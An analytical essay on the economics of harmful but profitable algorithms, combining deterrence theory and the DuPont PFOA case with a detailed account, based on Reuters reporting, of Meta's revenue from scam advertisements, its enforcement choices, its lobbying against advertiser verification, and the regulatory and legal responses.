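# When harmful algorithms are profitable: commercial incentives and social outcomes

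## How an algorithm that does harm can still make money

Firms use algorithms to rank search results, choose advertisements, set rents, approve or refuse insurance claims and answer questions. An algorithm here is any automated rule that turns data into such a decision, whether a programmer wrote the rule or a computer learned it from examples. Some of these algorithms harm people, and some firms have run harmful ones at a profit for years. A restaurant that makes its guests ill soon loses customers. Why doesn't a firm whose algorithm hurts people lose business in the same way?

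Harmful algorithms can make money mostly for a reason that predates computers. A buyer and a seller agree on a price that reflects their own gains and losses, but it leaves out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on other people. A firm has no financial reason to care about those costs unless someone else creates one. Customers, advertisers, investors and rivals can do so by withholding money or offering something better, which is called market discipline. Courts and regulators can do so with penalties. A harmful algorithm stays profitable where both kinds of pressure are weak. The technology publisher O'Reilly (2024) argued in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* that people can generally foresee this class of AI risk, because it comes from a mismatch between a company's incentives and society's interests rather than from any surprise in the technology.

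### Aiming at what can be counted

Often nobody at the firm wants the harm. A company may want satisfied users, but it cannot give a computer "satisfaction" as a goal, so it picks a proxy metric, a measurable quantity such as clicks that the algorithm optimises in place of what its designers or users care about. Services funded by advertising usually choose engagement, which means any user activity the firm can count, such as time spent, clicks, comments, shares and return visits. Firms find out which version of a product raises the metric by running A/B tests, experiments that show randomly chosen users different versions and compare the results. If version B brings 2% more clicks, the firm releases it to everyone.

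An A/B test gives a firm a good estimate of what it gains from a change, but it doesn't measure effects that nobody thought to record, and a two-week test will miss a harm that takes a year to appear. *The incompatible incentives of private sector AI* (Slee, 2019) describes the output of an algorithm that sorts people as a proxy for a less well-defined intent. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Slee added the corollary that "when a measure is not a target, it ceases to be optimized."

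The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) had already worked out the logic for human workers. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* studies an employer who hires someone for a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and that a flat salary would serve the pupils better.

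In the model behind this, a builder divides effort between care, which the homeowner cannot measure, and speed, which the homeowner can. An hour of either is equally tiring, and a job done with no care is worth nothing, however quickly it is finished. If the homeowner pays a bonus for speed, the builder puts every hour into speed, because care earns nothing extra, and the job becomes worthless. Without the bonus, the builder is indifferent between the two and will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that the best contract here is a fixed fee with no bonus, even for a builder who does not mind risk. If effort on speed takes less away from care, some bonus may be worth paying, but it should be smaller the harder care is to measure.

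The result applies to a product team whose bonus depends on engagement. The firm is arguably in a worse position with the algorithm. A fixed fee works for people because, the model assumes, they do a certain amount of decent work without a bonus, but a ranking algorithm must be given something to maximise. The firm can try to find a measure of what is being neglected and add it to the target, or it can impose limits. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that employers rely on such limits when they cannot assess performance well. Both remedies usually reduce the metric that brings in the money.

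Proxies can still be useful. People mostly click on things they want, and a search engine that ignored clicks would probably be worse. Problems arise when a count, such as clicks, doesn't reflect the benefit to users and the firm is paid according to the count.

### When customers can put a stop to it

Bad targets explain how the harm starts but not why it lasts, since a firm that sees its customers leaving can change the target. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examined how the threat of losing customers deters cheating in markets for ordinary goods. A seller can always cheat once by shipping something shoddy at full price, but if customers then stay away, it loses the extra profit on all their future purchases. Klein and Leffler derived the condition that a firm keeps its word when the present value of that profit exceeds the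 one-off gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 10%, repeat custom that brings in an extra $50 million of profit a year forever is worth $500 million, so a firm would be unwise to risk it for a one-off gain of $400 million.

With an algorithm, the same threat works only if the person harmed is the paying customer, can see the harm, can leave, and has a better rival to go to. All four conditions fail in ordinary ways.

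A navigation app that saves drivers two minutes by sending them down a quiet residential street pleases its users, but the residents can't take their business elsewhere because they aren't its customers. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) makes the same point about fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near an exploding chemical factory. Market forces do not penalise the firm, because the victims never bought anything from it. Users of services funded by advertising are partly in this position too, since advertisers pay for the service. When a swindler buys an advertisement on a social network, the network earns money from the sale, while the victim's loss does not appear in its accounts.

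Being able to see the harm matters just as much. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, which is sceptical of lawsuits, concedes the point: firms in a well-functioning market will supply the right level of safety without any liability, on the assumption that consumers are fully informed of the risks. Shopping on Amazon is an everyday case where they may not be. O'Reilly reported research in which the most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive than the results they displaced, and 33% lower in the ranking by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. A shopper who overpays for a kettle in this way still gets a kettle that boils water, and has no reason to complain. Amazon disputed the research, saying that it overstated limited data and that the store clearly marks advertisements as sponsored. Both things could be true: a label tells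 the shopper that somebody paid for the position, but not what the better kettle would have cost. (People can also see a harm perfectly well and carry on, because what they choose in the moment conflicts with what they want on reflection. Economists call these inconsistent preferences.)

Leaving a service can be hard even for someone who knows what is wrong with it. Slee gave the example of job seekers, who may not want to polish their LinkedIn profiles for a sorting algorithm but have little alternative if employers look there. Social networks are hard to leave because they hold a user's friends, photographs and old messages all in one place. O'Reilly counted the lack of data portability among the reasons Facebook kept profiting from personal data for longer than it should have.

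Sometimes customers have no better product to switch to. A parent who deletes a free mobile game because it pesters a child to buy extras may find that the next free game makes money the same way. The Klein and Leffler mechanism requires a firm to earn more than a perfectly competitive market would allow, since a firm with no extra profit has nothing to lose by cheating. O'Reilly complained of such profits, though he allowed that some of them are a fair reward for innovation. The two views are compatible because extra profit keeps a firm honest only if its customers can take that profit away by leaving.

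All four conditions can hold to varying degrees, and people other than users can also put pressure on the firm. Advertisers, for example, may leave a service that its users feel stuck with. Where the pressure is too weak, any restraint on the firm has to come from the law.

### What a penalty has to do

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of the alternatives, so offenders may differ from other people only in their costs and benefits. Deterrence depends on both the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. For a risk-neutral person or firm, only the product of the two, the expected penalty, matters, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as much as a certain fine of $100. Heyes (1998),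 reviewing the economics of enforcement, wrote that a risk-neutral, profit-maximising firm complies with regulation only if compliance costs no more than the probability of detection times the penalty.

Becker treated crime as one kind of activity that imposes external costs, and defined the net damage to society as the harm to others minus the gain to offenders. He then asked how much enforcement is worth paying for. Detection is expensive because it takes police, judges and equipment, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously.

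Liability is a weaker deterrent for firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because they can lose only what they have. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might therefore spend too little on safety at a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem, because part of the premium would cover losses that the owner would not otherwise have to bear.

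Shavell went through the possible remedies and found a flaw in each:

- Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the expected harm through its premiums. But if the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, the firm may take less care than before.
- A minimum level of assets keeps out firms that could have paid for the expected harm, though not for the worst case.
- Extending liability to a parent company or other related party works to the extent that this party has money and control.
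- Safety regulation can be only as good as the regulator's knowledge.
- Criminal penalties reach people with no assets, at a high cost to society.

Insurers probably find precautions harder to monitor in software than in buildings, because an inspector can count sprinklers but a firm may change its ranking algorithm every week. The limit that a firm's assets place on the damages it can pay seldom matters for the largest technology companies, but it matters a lot for a start-up or an advertiser that can disappear quickly.

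### The firm's decision as a formula

Time is the missing piece. A firm collects the profit from a harmful algorithm at once and pays any penalty years later, and a dollar in five years is worth less than a dollar today. Let g be the extra profit per year from the harmful version compared with a safer one, r the yearly discount rate, and F a penalty that the firm pays with probability q after T years, at which point the practice stops. The harmful version pays if

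g(1 − (1+r)^−T)/r > qF/(1+r)^T

The left side is the sum of T yearly profits, each discounted to the present. The right side is the expected penalty, discounted over the whole wait. Market discipline affects g, which shrinks if customers leave because of the harm. If enough of them leave, g becomes negative and the firm drops the algorithm without court action.

Suppose a harmful version of an algorithm earns a firm an extra $100 million a year, and the firm faces an even chance of a $500 million penalty after five years. At a discount rate of 10%, the five years of profit are worth $379 million today. The expected penalty is $250 million, which is worth $155 million today. The firm comes out $224 million ahead. It would still be ahead if the penalty were certain, because $500 million in five years is worth only $310 million today.

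Solving for F gives g((1+r)^T − 1)/(rq) as the smallest penalty that deters. This is the profit accumulated by the day of payment, with interest, divided by the probability of having to pay. Here that profit with interest is $611 million and the probability is one half, so the penalty would have to be about $1.22 billion. A longer wait or a lower probability raises this figure quickly.

| Years until the penalty | Certain to pay | 50% chance | 10% chance |
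|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100m | $200m | $1.0bn |
| 2 | $210m | $420m | $2.1bn |
| 5 | $611m | $1.22bn | $6.1bn |
| 10 | $1.59bn | $3.19bn | $15.9bn |

If the firm in the example has an even chance of having to pay, a $500 million penalty will deter it only if the penalty arrives within about two years and four months. Shavell's point also implies that no fine, however large, will deter the firm if it will have less than $1.22 billion when the case ends.

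Society loses when the harm exceeds the total benefits, including those to users and the firm, whether or not the firm makes money. If the algorithm in the example does $300 million of harm a year and benefits only the firm, society is $200 million a year worse off even though the firm profits. If it does $60 million of harm and its users gain $50 million, society is $90 million a year better off, and the firm's profit is the same. In the second case, a penalty large enough to stop the firm would make society worse off, though the people harmed might reasonably ask for compensation.

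The formula assumes a firm that cares only about money, is neutral about risk and knows its own odds. Real firms fit this imperfectly, and outsiders can rarely check how well, because the relevant numbers are in internal documents. The chemical company DuPont is one of the few cases where those numbers became public. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses court records to reconstruct a decision the company made in 1984. DuPont made Teflon with PFOA, a toxic chemical that does not break down, and its executives had just learned that PFOA was in the drinking water near their plant. They could have stopped using it or burned off the emissions, but they carried on and doubled production.

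Burning off the emissions would have cost $18.8 million in 1984 money. By 2017 DuPont had paid somewhat over $1 billion in settlements and fines, but most of that came decades later, so the total was worth only about $100 million when discounted to 1984. Polluting was therefore profitable if the executives put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%. Shapira and Zingales could not establish what chance the executives had in mind, but argued that it was very likely lower, because it took several strokes of luck for DuPont to be punished. For example, a corporate defence lawyer switched sides, and West Virginia's highest court had only just adopted the legal doctrine that sustained the residents' class action. Four independent events, each with even odds, would all occur about 6% of the time.

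The calculation is quite different for society as a whole. On a deliberately low estimate, which covers six diseases among 70,000 neighbours, the pollution did $369 million of harm. The profits from Teflon were worth about $1.1 billion, so keeping the product might have been justified even after counting that harm. But refusing a remedy that cost $18.8 million made no sense for society. A harmful algorithm should likewise be compared with the realistic alternative, which is often a slightly less profitable version of the same service and seldom no service at all.

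In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A firm that runs its own A/B tests also chooses what they measure, and it has a reason not to measure harm, because evidence of harm raises q.

### The case for trusting the market

Many economists think the problem is smaller than this suggests. In a 2022 survey of leading financial economists cited by Shapira and Zingales, 47% disagreed that profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities and 30% agreed. Polinsky and Shavell made perhaps the most careful optimistic argument, which covers harm to a firm's own customers. They argue that lawsuits add little for widely sold products, because sales fall when a product hurts people and regulators already watch these products. Researchers had studied several of them and found no measurable gain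 in safety from liability for any. The two sides in a lawsuit also spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim, and the resulting higher prices deter some people from buying products that would have benefited them.

The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly criticised this argument, and Polinsky and Shavell defended it in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. Much of the argument should apply to algorithms, because the biggest platforms have enormous numbers of users and constant press attention, and their benefits can be very large. Even O'Reilly wrote that Amazon's product search had saved everyone time and money. But the argument is weakest where the four conditions fail. Polinsky and Shavell thought the case for liability was stronger when the victims are strangers to the firm, and their mechanism works only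 if customers can connect an injury to a product. Customers can easily do that when a kettle explodes, but not when a feed leaves a small fraction of its users somewhat more anxious after two years.

Shapira and Zingales similarly concluded that concern for reputation deters firms from causing harms that are immediate, concentrated and certain, but not harms that are delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. By the time the news about DuPont came out, nearly all of its managers from the 1980s had died or retired, and the press did not mention the rest. They also doubted that larger penalties alone would help, because a firm that fears a larger fine has more reason to hide the evidence.

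Theory therefore does not settle whether a given algorithm will keep doing harm at a profit. That depends on who pays the firm, who is harmed, and whether the people harmed can see the harm and leave for something better. It also matters how long the profit has lasted in past cases, and what ended it or failed to end it.

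## Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took in $164.5 billion in 2024, almost all of it from advertising. Some of the advertisers were scammers, and their victims' losses were an externality of the ad sales.

In November and December 2025, Reuters reported how Meta's staff had measured the scam advertising business and what the company had decided to do about it. The reporters, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, worked from internal documents that Meta's finance, legal, engineering, lobbying and safety departments had produced over four years. They won a Pulitzer Prize for the series, and the Pulitzer Prizes have reprinted it. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents were selective and distorted the company's approach. Any leak is selective, and on several points Meta's reply changes what can be concluded from a figure.

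### How a suspected scam reaches a user

Whenever someone scrolls through Facebook or Instagram, advertisers compete for the next free slot in an ad auction, the automated bidding that decides which advertisement a user sees and what the advertiser pays. Meta combines the auction with software that predicts what each user will like, and with a fraud classifier, a program that estimates how likely an advertiser is to be a swindler. An ad passes through these steps:

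1. The advertiser opens an account, which takes an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth, and chooses the countries where the ad will run.
2. Before the bidding, the classifier estimates the probability that the advertiser is committing fraud.
3. If the estimate is at least 95%, Meta bans the advertiser.
4. If the estimate is lower but the advertiser still looks like a probable scammer, the ad stays in the auction and the advertiser has to pay more to win. Meta introduced these "penalty bids" in 2024.
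5. The personalisation software steers the ad towards users whose past behaviour suggests interest. Someone who clicks on one scam ad is therefore likely to see more of them.

Meta's 95% threshold for banning advertisers is high. If the classifier's estimates are accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers it scores at 90% are fraudsters, and Meta keeps selling ads to all 100. Let L be the cost of banning an honest advertiser by mistake, and S the cost of leaving a fraudster active. At a probability p of fraud, a ban is worthwhile if pS > (1 − p)L, so the break-even probability is L/(L + S), which equals 95% when L is 19 times S. A firm could easily reach that ratio by counting only its own money, because it loses an honest advertiser's spending when it bans one by mistake, while most of the damage a fraudster does falls on users. The ratio is much harder to reach if S includes the victims' losses.

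Penalty bids, which make suspected scammers pay more to win an ad slot, give Meta an option between banning them and doing nothing. They remove the least lucrative scams but leave those that take the most money from users. For example, if an honest shop bids $10 to show its ad a thousand times and the penalty doubles what a suspected scammer must pay to beat that bid, the scammer must pay about $20. (The real size of the penalty is not public.) A scam that earns $15 per thousand showings would drop out, and users would see the shop's ad. A scam that earns $30 would still run, and Meta would collect about $20 for the slot.

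A penalty bid works like the taxes economists often recommend for activities that impose costs on others, except that Meta keeps the proceeds. Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If that is right, penalty bids were not designed to make more money from fraud, though the higher prices offset part of the loss.

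Under the policy, Meta could also charge an advertiser more instead of banning it. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It responded by charging the company more. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company. Reuters went to the residential street in a mountain town where the company listed its headquarters and found that the address did not exist.

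Personalisation harms users without anyone intending it, because the software treats clicks as a proxy for interest. That is reasonable for shoes or holidays, but a click on a scam ad is also evidence that the person might fall for the scam. Horwitz tested the system by buying ads that offered a return of 10% a week, or more than 14,000% a year. Meta's software offered ten AI-generated variants, one of which read, "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He declined them and ran his own version, which reached more than 20,000 users in a week and drew over three dozen inquiries, including one from a man who had been up all night looking for work.

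Advertisers could keep running ads after being flagged for fraud. A small advertiser had to collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some of the biggest spenders collected more than 500 strikes and kept their accounts. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

### What the scams were worth to Meta

In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a category that also includes illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious health products. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said Meta had later found a lower figure, because the first count included many legitimate ads. He declined to give the new number. Meta also told Platformer that the share was less than 10% but gave no alternative figure, according to the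 newsletter's article *Meta has a scam problem*, published just after the first report.

A rough first count could well have included honest advertisers, but a count of ads that break Meta's rules would also miss some scams. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's rules. The rest, which included offers of fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

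In a narrower estimate, Meta's staff calculated that the company's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. That is roughly $1.28 per thousand showings. Stone's objection about over-counting concerned the 10.1% figure, and Reuters quoted no separate correction of the $7 billion.

Meta expected regulators to fine it up to $1 billion over scam ads. According to a document from November 2024, it took $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the most legal risk, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. At that rate, Meta would earn $1 billion from these ads in about 52 days. In the deterrence formula, the penalty is nearly certain but still too small to deter Meta. The same document said that the leadership had decided to act only in response to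 impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

These figures are all revenue, but the formula uses profit. At the 40% operating margin that Meta (2026) reported for the third quarter of 2025, $7 billion of revenue would yield $2.8 billion of operating profit. At the 20% margin of a year later, it would yield $1.4 billion. Even the lower annual profit exceeds the entire expected fine. But average margins are only a rough guide. Showing one more ad costs Meta very little, so the true margin on scam ads is probably higher than average. However, when a scam ad is removed, the next bidder takes the slot and also pays Meta. Meta would therefore lose only the difference between the two payments, plus whatever it loses because the remaining advertisers face less competition, and nobody has published that total.

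Meta also set a revenue guardrail, a limit on how much revenue a safety measure could cost the firm. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Lost revenue from both scams and honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward the limit. Meta earned about 25 times that amount from higher-risk ads in six months. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge seems to have treated it as one, telling colleagues, "Let's be cautious," and "We have specific revenue guardrails."

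Meta's best evidence of progress was that user reports of scam ads fell 58% over 18 months and that it removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025 up to early November. The fall in reports is encouraging, but users may also have stopped reporting because it did no good. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Those reports were about messages, not ads, but users whose reports get no result probably won't file more. Platformer made a similar objection. The removals are also hard to interpret, since a large number can mean strict enforcement or a lot of fraud. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, and no platform publishes how many get through.

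Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue that came from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. After executives presented Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, with a "moderate" plan in October 2024, they settled on targets of 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The plan focused on countries where Meta feared regulators would act soon. Because total revenue was growing quickly, cutting the share would not reduce the amount by much. Meta's revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, and 7.3% of that is nearly $15 billion.

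Users did little to force a faster change, since they can't easily tell how much fraud a platform carries and most never lose money to it. *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) describes an internal memo according to which people distrusted Meta but kept logging in. Honest advertisers have more leverage, and there is some evidence that it worked. In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem, but told staff to concentrate on fraudsters who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams risked upsetting advertisers and public figures. Market pressure therefore protected people whose money or fame Meta wanted, while ordinary users who lost money to unknown brands had no such influence.

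### The crackdown on ads from China

China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to foreigners. This advertising brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. Meta calculated that about 19% of the money, over $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and that roughly a quarter of all such ads on its platforms worldwide came from China.

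Part of the cause was the way Meta sold the ads. It paid 11 large Chinese agencies a commission of about 10% to find advertisers, and these agencies lent their accounts to smaller agencies, so Meta often did not know who the final customer was. Meta also gave ads from the large agencies a protection it called "mistake prevention". When its automated systems flagged one of these ads, the ad kept running until a human reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. Staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

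In 2024 Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and in the second half of the year the banned share fell from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late 2024, the team was "asked to pause" after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. Half the ads from newly approved agencies violated its safety rules, and Meta reimposed the freeze before the end of the year. By the middle of 2025 the banned share had risen to about 16%.

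Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, that Zuckerberg did not order its closure, and that his instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg had done. Whoever made the decision, the numbers suggest that Meta could halve the problem within months, and they show roughly what that would cost. Ten percentage points of the Chinese revenue is about $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of Meta's total revenue in 2024. That is more than seven times the following year's 0.15% guardrail, although replacement ads would have recovered some of it.

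Scammers may have changed their behaviour for other reasons, since this was not a controlled experiment. But later decisions fit the view that revenue mattered a great deal. In February 2025 managers dropped the aim of bringing Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and chose to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was part of an effort to focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide. In May staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of violating ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from accounts under the agencies' protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million, and expected the advertisers to return through other accounts. Stone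 said these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

### The cost of checking who advertises

A banned scammer can return with a new email address. The obvious remedy is universal advertiser verification, under which every advertiser must pass an identity check before a platform accepts its ads. Google announced in 2020 that it would adopt this gradually, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta began requiring identity documents for political ads in the United States in 2018, after Russian advertisers posed as American activists during the 2016 election.

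Meta's staff thought that verifying advertisers would work and that the company could introduce it in any country in less than six weeks. A 2022 analysis found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or low-quality products. But the staff estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion to implement and reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year at the 2024 level. Some managers also worried about a paid badge programme, which charged businesses up to $349.99 a month for a package that included an identity check.

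Meta adopted what the documents call a "reactive only" stance, under which it would lobby against mandatory advertiser verification and accept it only where the law required it. An internal "playbook" described how to delay such requirements. A year before it expected a new rule, Meta would offer the regulator a voluntary scheme and ask for time to see how it worked. Six months later it would impose checks on "new and risky" advertisers. If the regulator still mandated verification, Meta would ask for an extension.

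Stone denied that Meta tried to stall regulators, and said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools. He is right that verification has limits. A determined criminal can buy a verified account or forge documents, and consultants whom Meta hired to study the Chinese market found a trade in both. Partial verification may also be a sincere measure. *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) announced checks for advertisers who met Meta's risk criteria, which is what a company would do if it believed that those advertisers posed most of the danger. But it is also the halfway step that the playbook recommends, and Thailand was one of the markets where Meta had used the playbook.

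In November 2024, Meta staff proposed a public goal of verifying all advertisers, partly because the company could then "set our own definitions of verification". They planned to announce the goal in the first half of 2025, but postponed it and then cancelled it when the leadership changed its mind.

### Japan and Taiwan

In 2024 Japanese officials were angry about fake investment schemes and AI-generated celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that Japan would make advertiser verification compulsory. Meta's staff noticed that the officials judged the company by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to look for scams, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. They wrote that the aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators,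 investigators and journalists". In the last week of the effort they found fewer than 100 such ads, with none on the last four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not mandate verification.

The officials were using their searches of the library as a sample of all the ads in Japan. Once Meta removed the ads that those searches would find, the results revealed little about the remaining ads, as Goodhart's law would predict. Stone said there was nothing misleading about the removals, because Meta took the ads off its platforms as well as out of the library. Meta did remove them from both, and each deletion may have saved somebody from a fraud. Meta then extended the method to other countries, using keyword lists designed to imitate regulators' searches.

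A 2023 law in Taiwan ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time, and regulators agreed. In 2024, after seeing too little improvement, they demanded that platforms verify all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, making it cheaper to leave the market than to stay and not comply. Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

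The size of the fine, $180,000 per ad, explains much of its effect. Meta had calculated that about 18% of its advertising business in Taiwan, or $342 million a year, broke its rules, which implies total sales there of $1.9 billion. Fines for about 10,600 ads would equal all of that revenue, and far fewer would wipe out the profit. The total also grew with the number of violations, and anyone who saw a scam ad could report it through a government portal. By contrast, the $1 billion that Meta expected to pay elsewhere was roughly the same whether it showed 10 billion scam ads or 20 billion. Taiwan hardly had to use its power, fining Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025.

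How well did it work? Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs said that over a year the stricter rules cut the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of ads that impersonated someone by 94%. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which also requires verification, showed an immediate fall in scam ads of at most 29%. These estimates look contradictory, but they measure different things:

- The ministry counted two kinds of scam, the ones its policy was aimed at, while Meta's figure covered scam ads in general.
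- The ministry measured the change over a year, and Meta measured the immediate effect.
- Taiwan had introduced more than verification. It also scanned Meta's platforms with its own AI system, took reports from citizens and set up partnerships to detect scams. The ministry's figures reflect all of this together with the threat of fines.

The first difference could account for most of the gap. If investment and impersonation scams made up 30% of all scam ads and fell by 95%, while the rest did not change, the total would fall by 28.5%. The 30% is only an illustration, since neither side has published the actual share. Scammers may also have switched to other kinds of fraud, which would increase other scam ads without affecting the ministry's figures. Both organisations also had reasons to prefer their own number, since the ministry was assessing its own policy and Meta did not want that policy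 to spread. I would not treat either figure as the effect of verification alone. The larger numbers are better evidence of what a government can achieve with a package of measures, and the 29% is probably closer to the initial effect of an identity check alone.

### Where the blocked ads went

Some of the harm avoided in Taiwan moved to other countries. Scammers usually target several countries with each ad. If Meta blocks an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, the auction spends the same budget on users in the other target countries, who then see the ad more often. Meta's staff observed this in experiments and wrote in March 2025 that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries". They added, "This would go for harm as well." When Horwitz bought his test ads, Meta's system did not let him target Taiwan or Singapore, but he ran the ads in the United States, Britain,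 the European Union, India and Brazil.

Rerouting blocked ads to other countries means that a national rule costs Meta little, because the company recovers much of the lost revenue abroad. It also means that the results of national rules can't be added up to get a global total, so a 29% fall in Taiwan might correspond to a much smaller fall worldwide. The effect should weaken as more countries adopt verification, since fewer countries will remain where the blocked ads can run. Each new mandate also gives the remaining countries a stronger reason to act, as staff warned in briefing notes prepared for Zuckerberg. Reuters could not determine whether he saw them.

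### Lawsuits, Europe and a promise to verify

Plaintiffs soon cited the Reuters reports in court. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, alleging that it knowingly exposed users to fraud. The Consumer Federation of America sued in April 2026, and Santa Clara County in California in May. In September, three users who had lost money filed a class action in San Francisco. As MediaPost reported in *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026), they alleged that ads on Facebook or Instagram had led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to transfer money or cryptocurrency that they could not get back.

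On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over scam ads. *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reported that the state wants a civil penalty for each violation, repayment to consumers, the surrender of Meta's gains and a court order to address scam ads. Because the penalty would apply to each violation, the total could grow with the number of ads, as in Taiwan. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) described one of the complaint's examples, an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions.

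The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, alleged that Meta not only failed to notice scam ads but helped to create and refine them, and used its data on account holders to find vulnerable people, such as the elderly. This matters because American law largely protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them, but gives weaker protection for material that a website helps to create. AI tools that rewrite ads make it harder to distinguish between the two. According to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, Meta's terms made advertisers solely responsible for its AI edits from 30 October 2026. Such terms can move costs from Meta to an honest advertiser, but they are of little use against a scammer who has disappeared with the money.

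Meta called the Rhode Island suit "unfounded". Stone said the attorney general had refused to discuss the company's protections, and cited Meta's removal of more than 159 million scam ads in a year, wider advertiser verification and new warnings for users. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes an operation in which Meta and 14 other technology companies helped police from ten countries pursue West African scam networks.

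None of these suits had produced a reported judgment on scam ads by early December 2026, so the largest penalties were still hypothetical. But Meta may have to pay more than the $1 billion it once expected, especially after a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion in a privacy case the day before Rhode Island sued.

On 3 December, the European Commission preliminarily concluded that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor taken effective measures against them (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had found millions of deceptive ads, shown billions of times in the EU, and it named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. ABC News reported in *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026)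 that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and that the company's 2025 revenue was over $200 billion.

The maximum fine would therefore be more than $12 billion. Meta estimates that universal verification could cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $9.6 billion a year at 2025 levels. A single maximum fine would exceed one year of that loss but not two, and the Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024. The threat is stronger if Meta expects the Commission to require changes as well as a fine.

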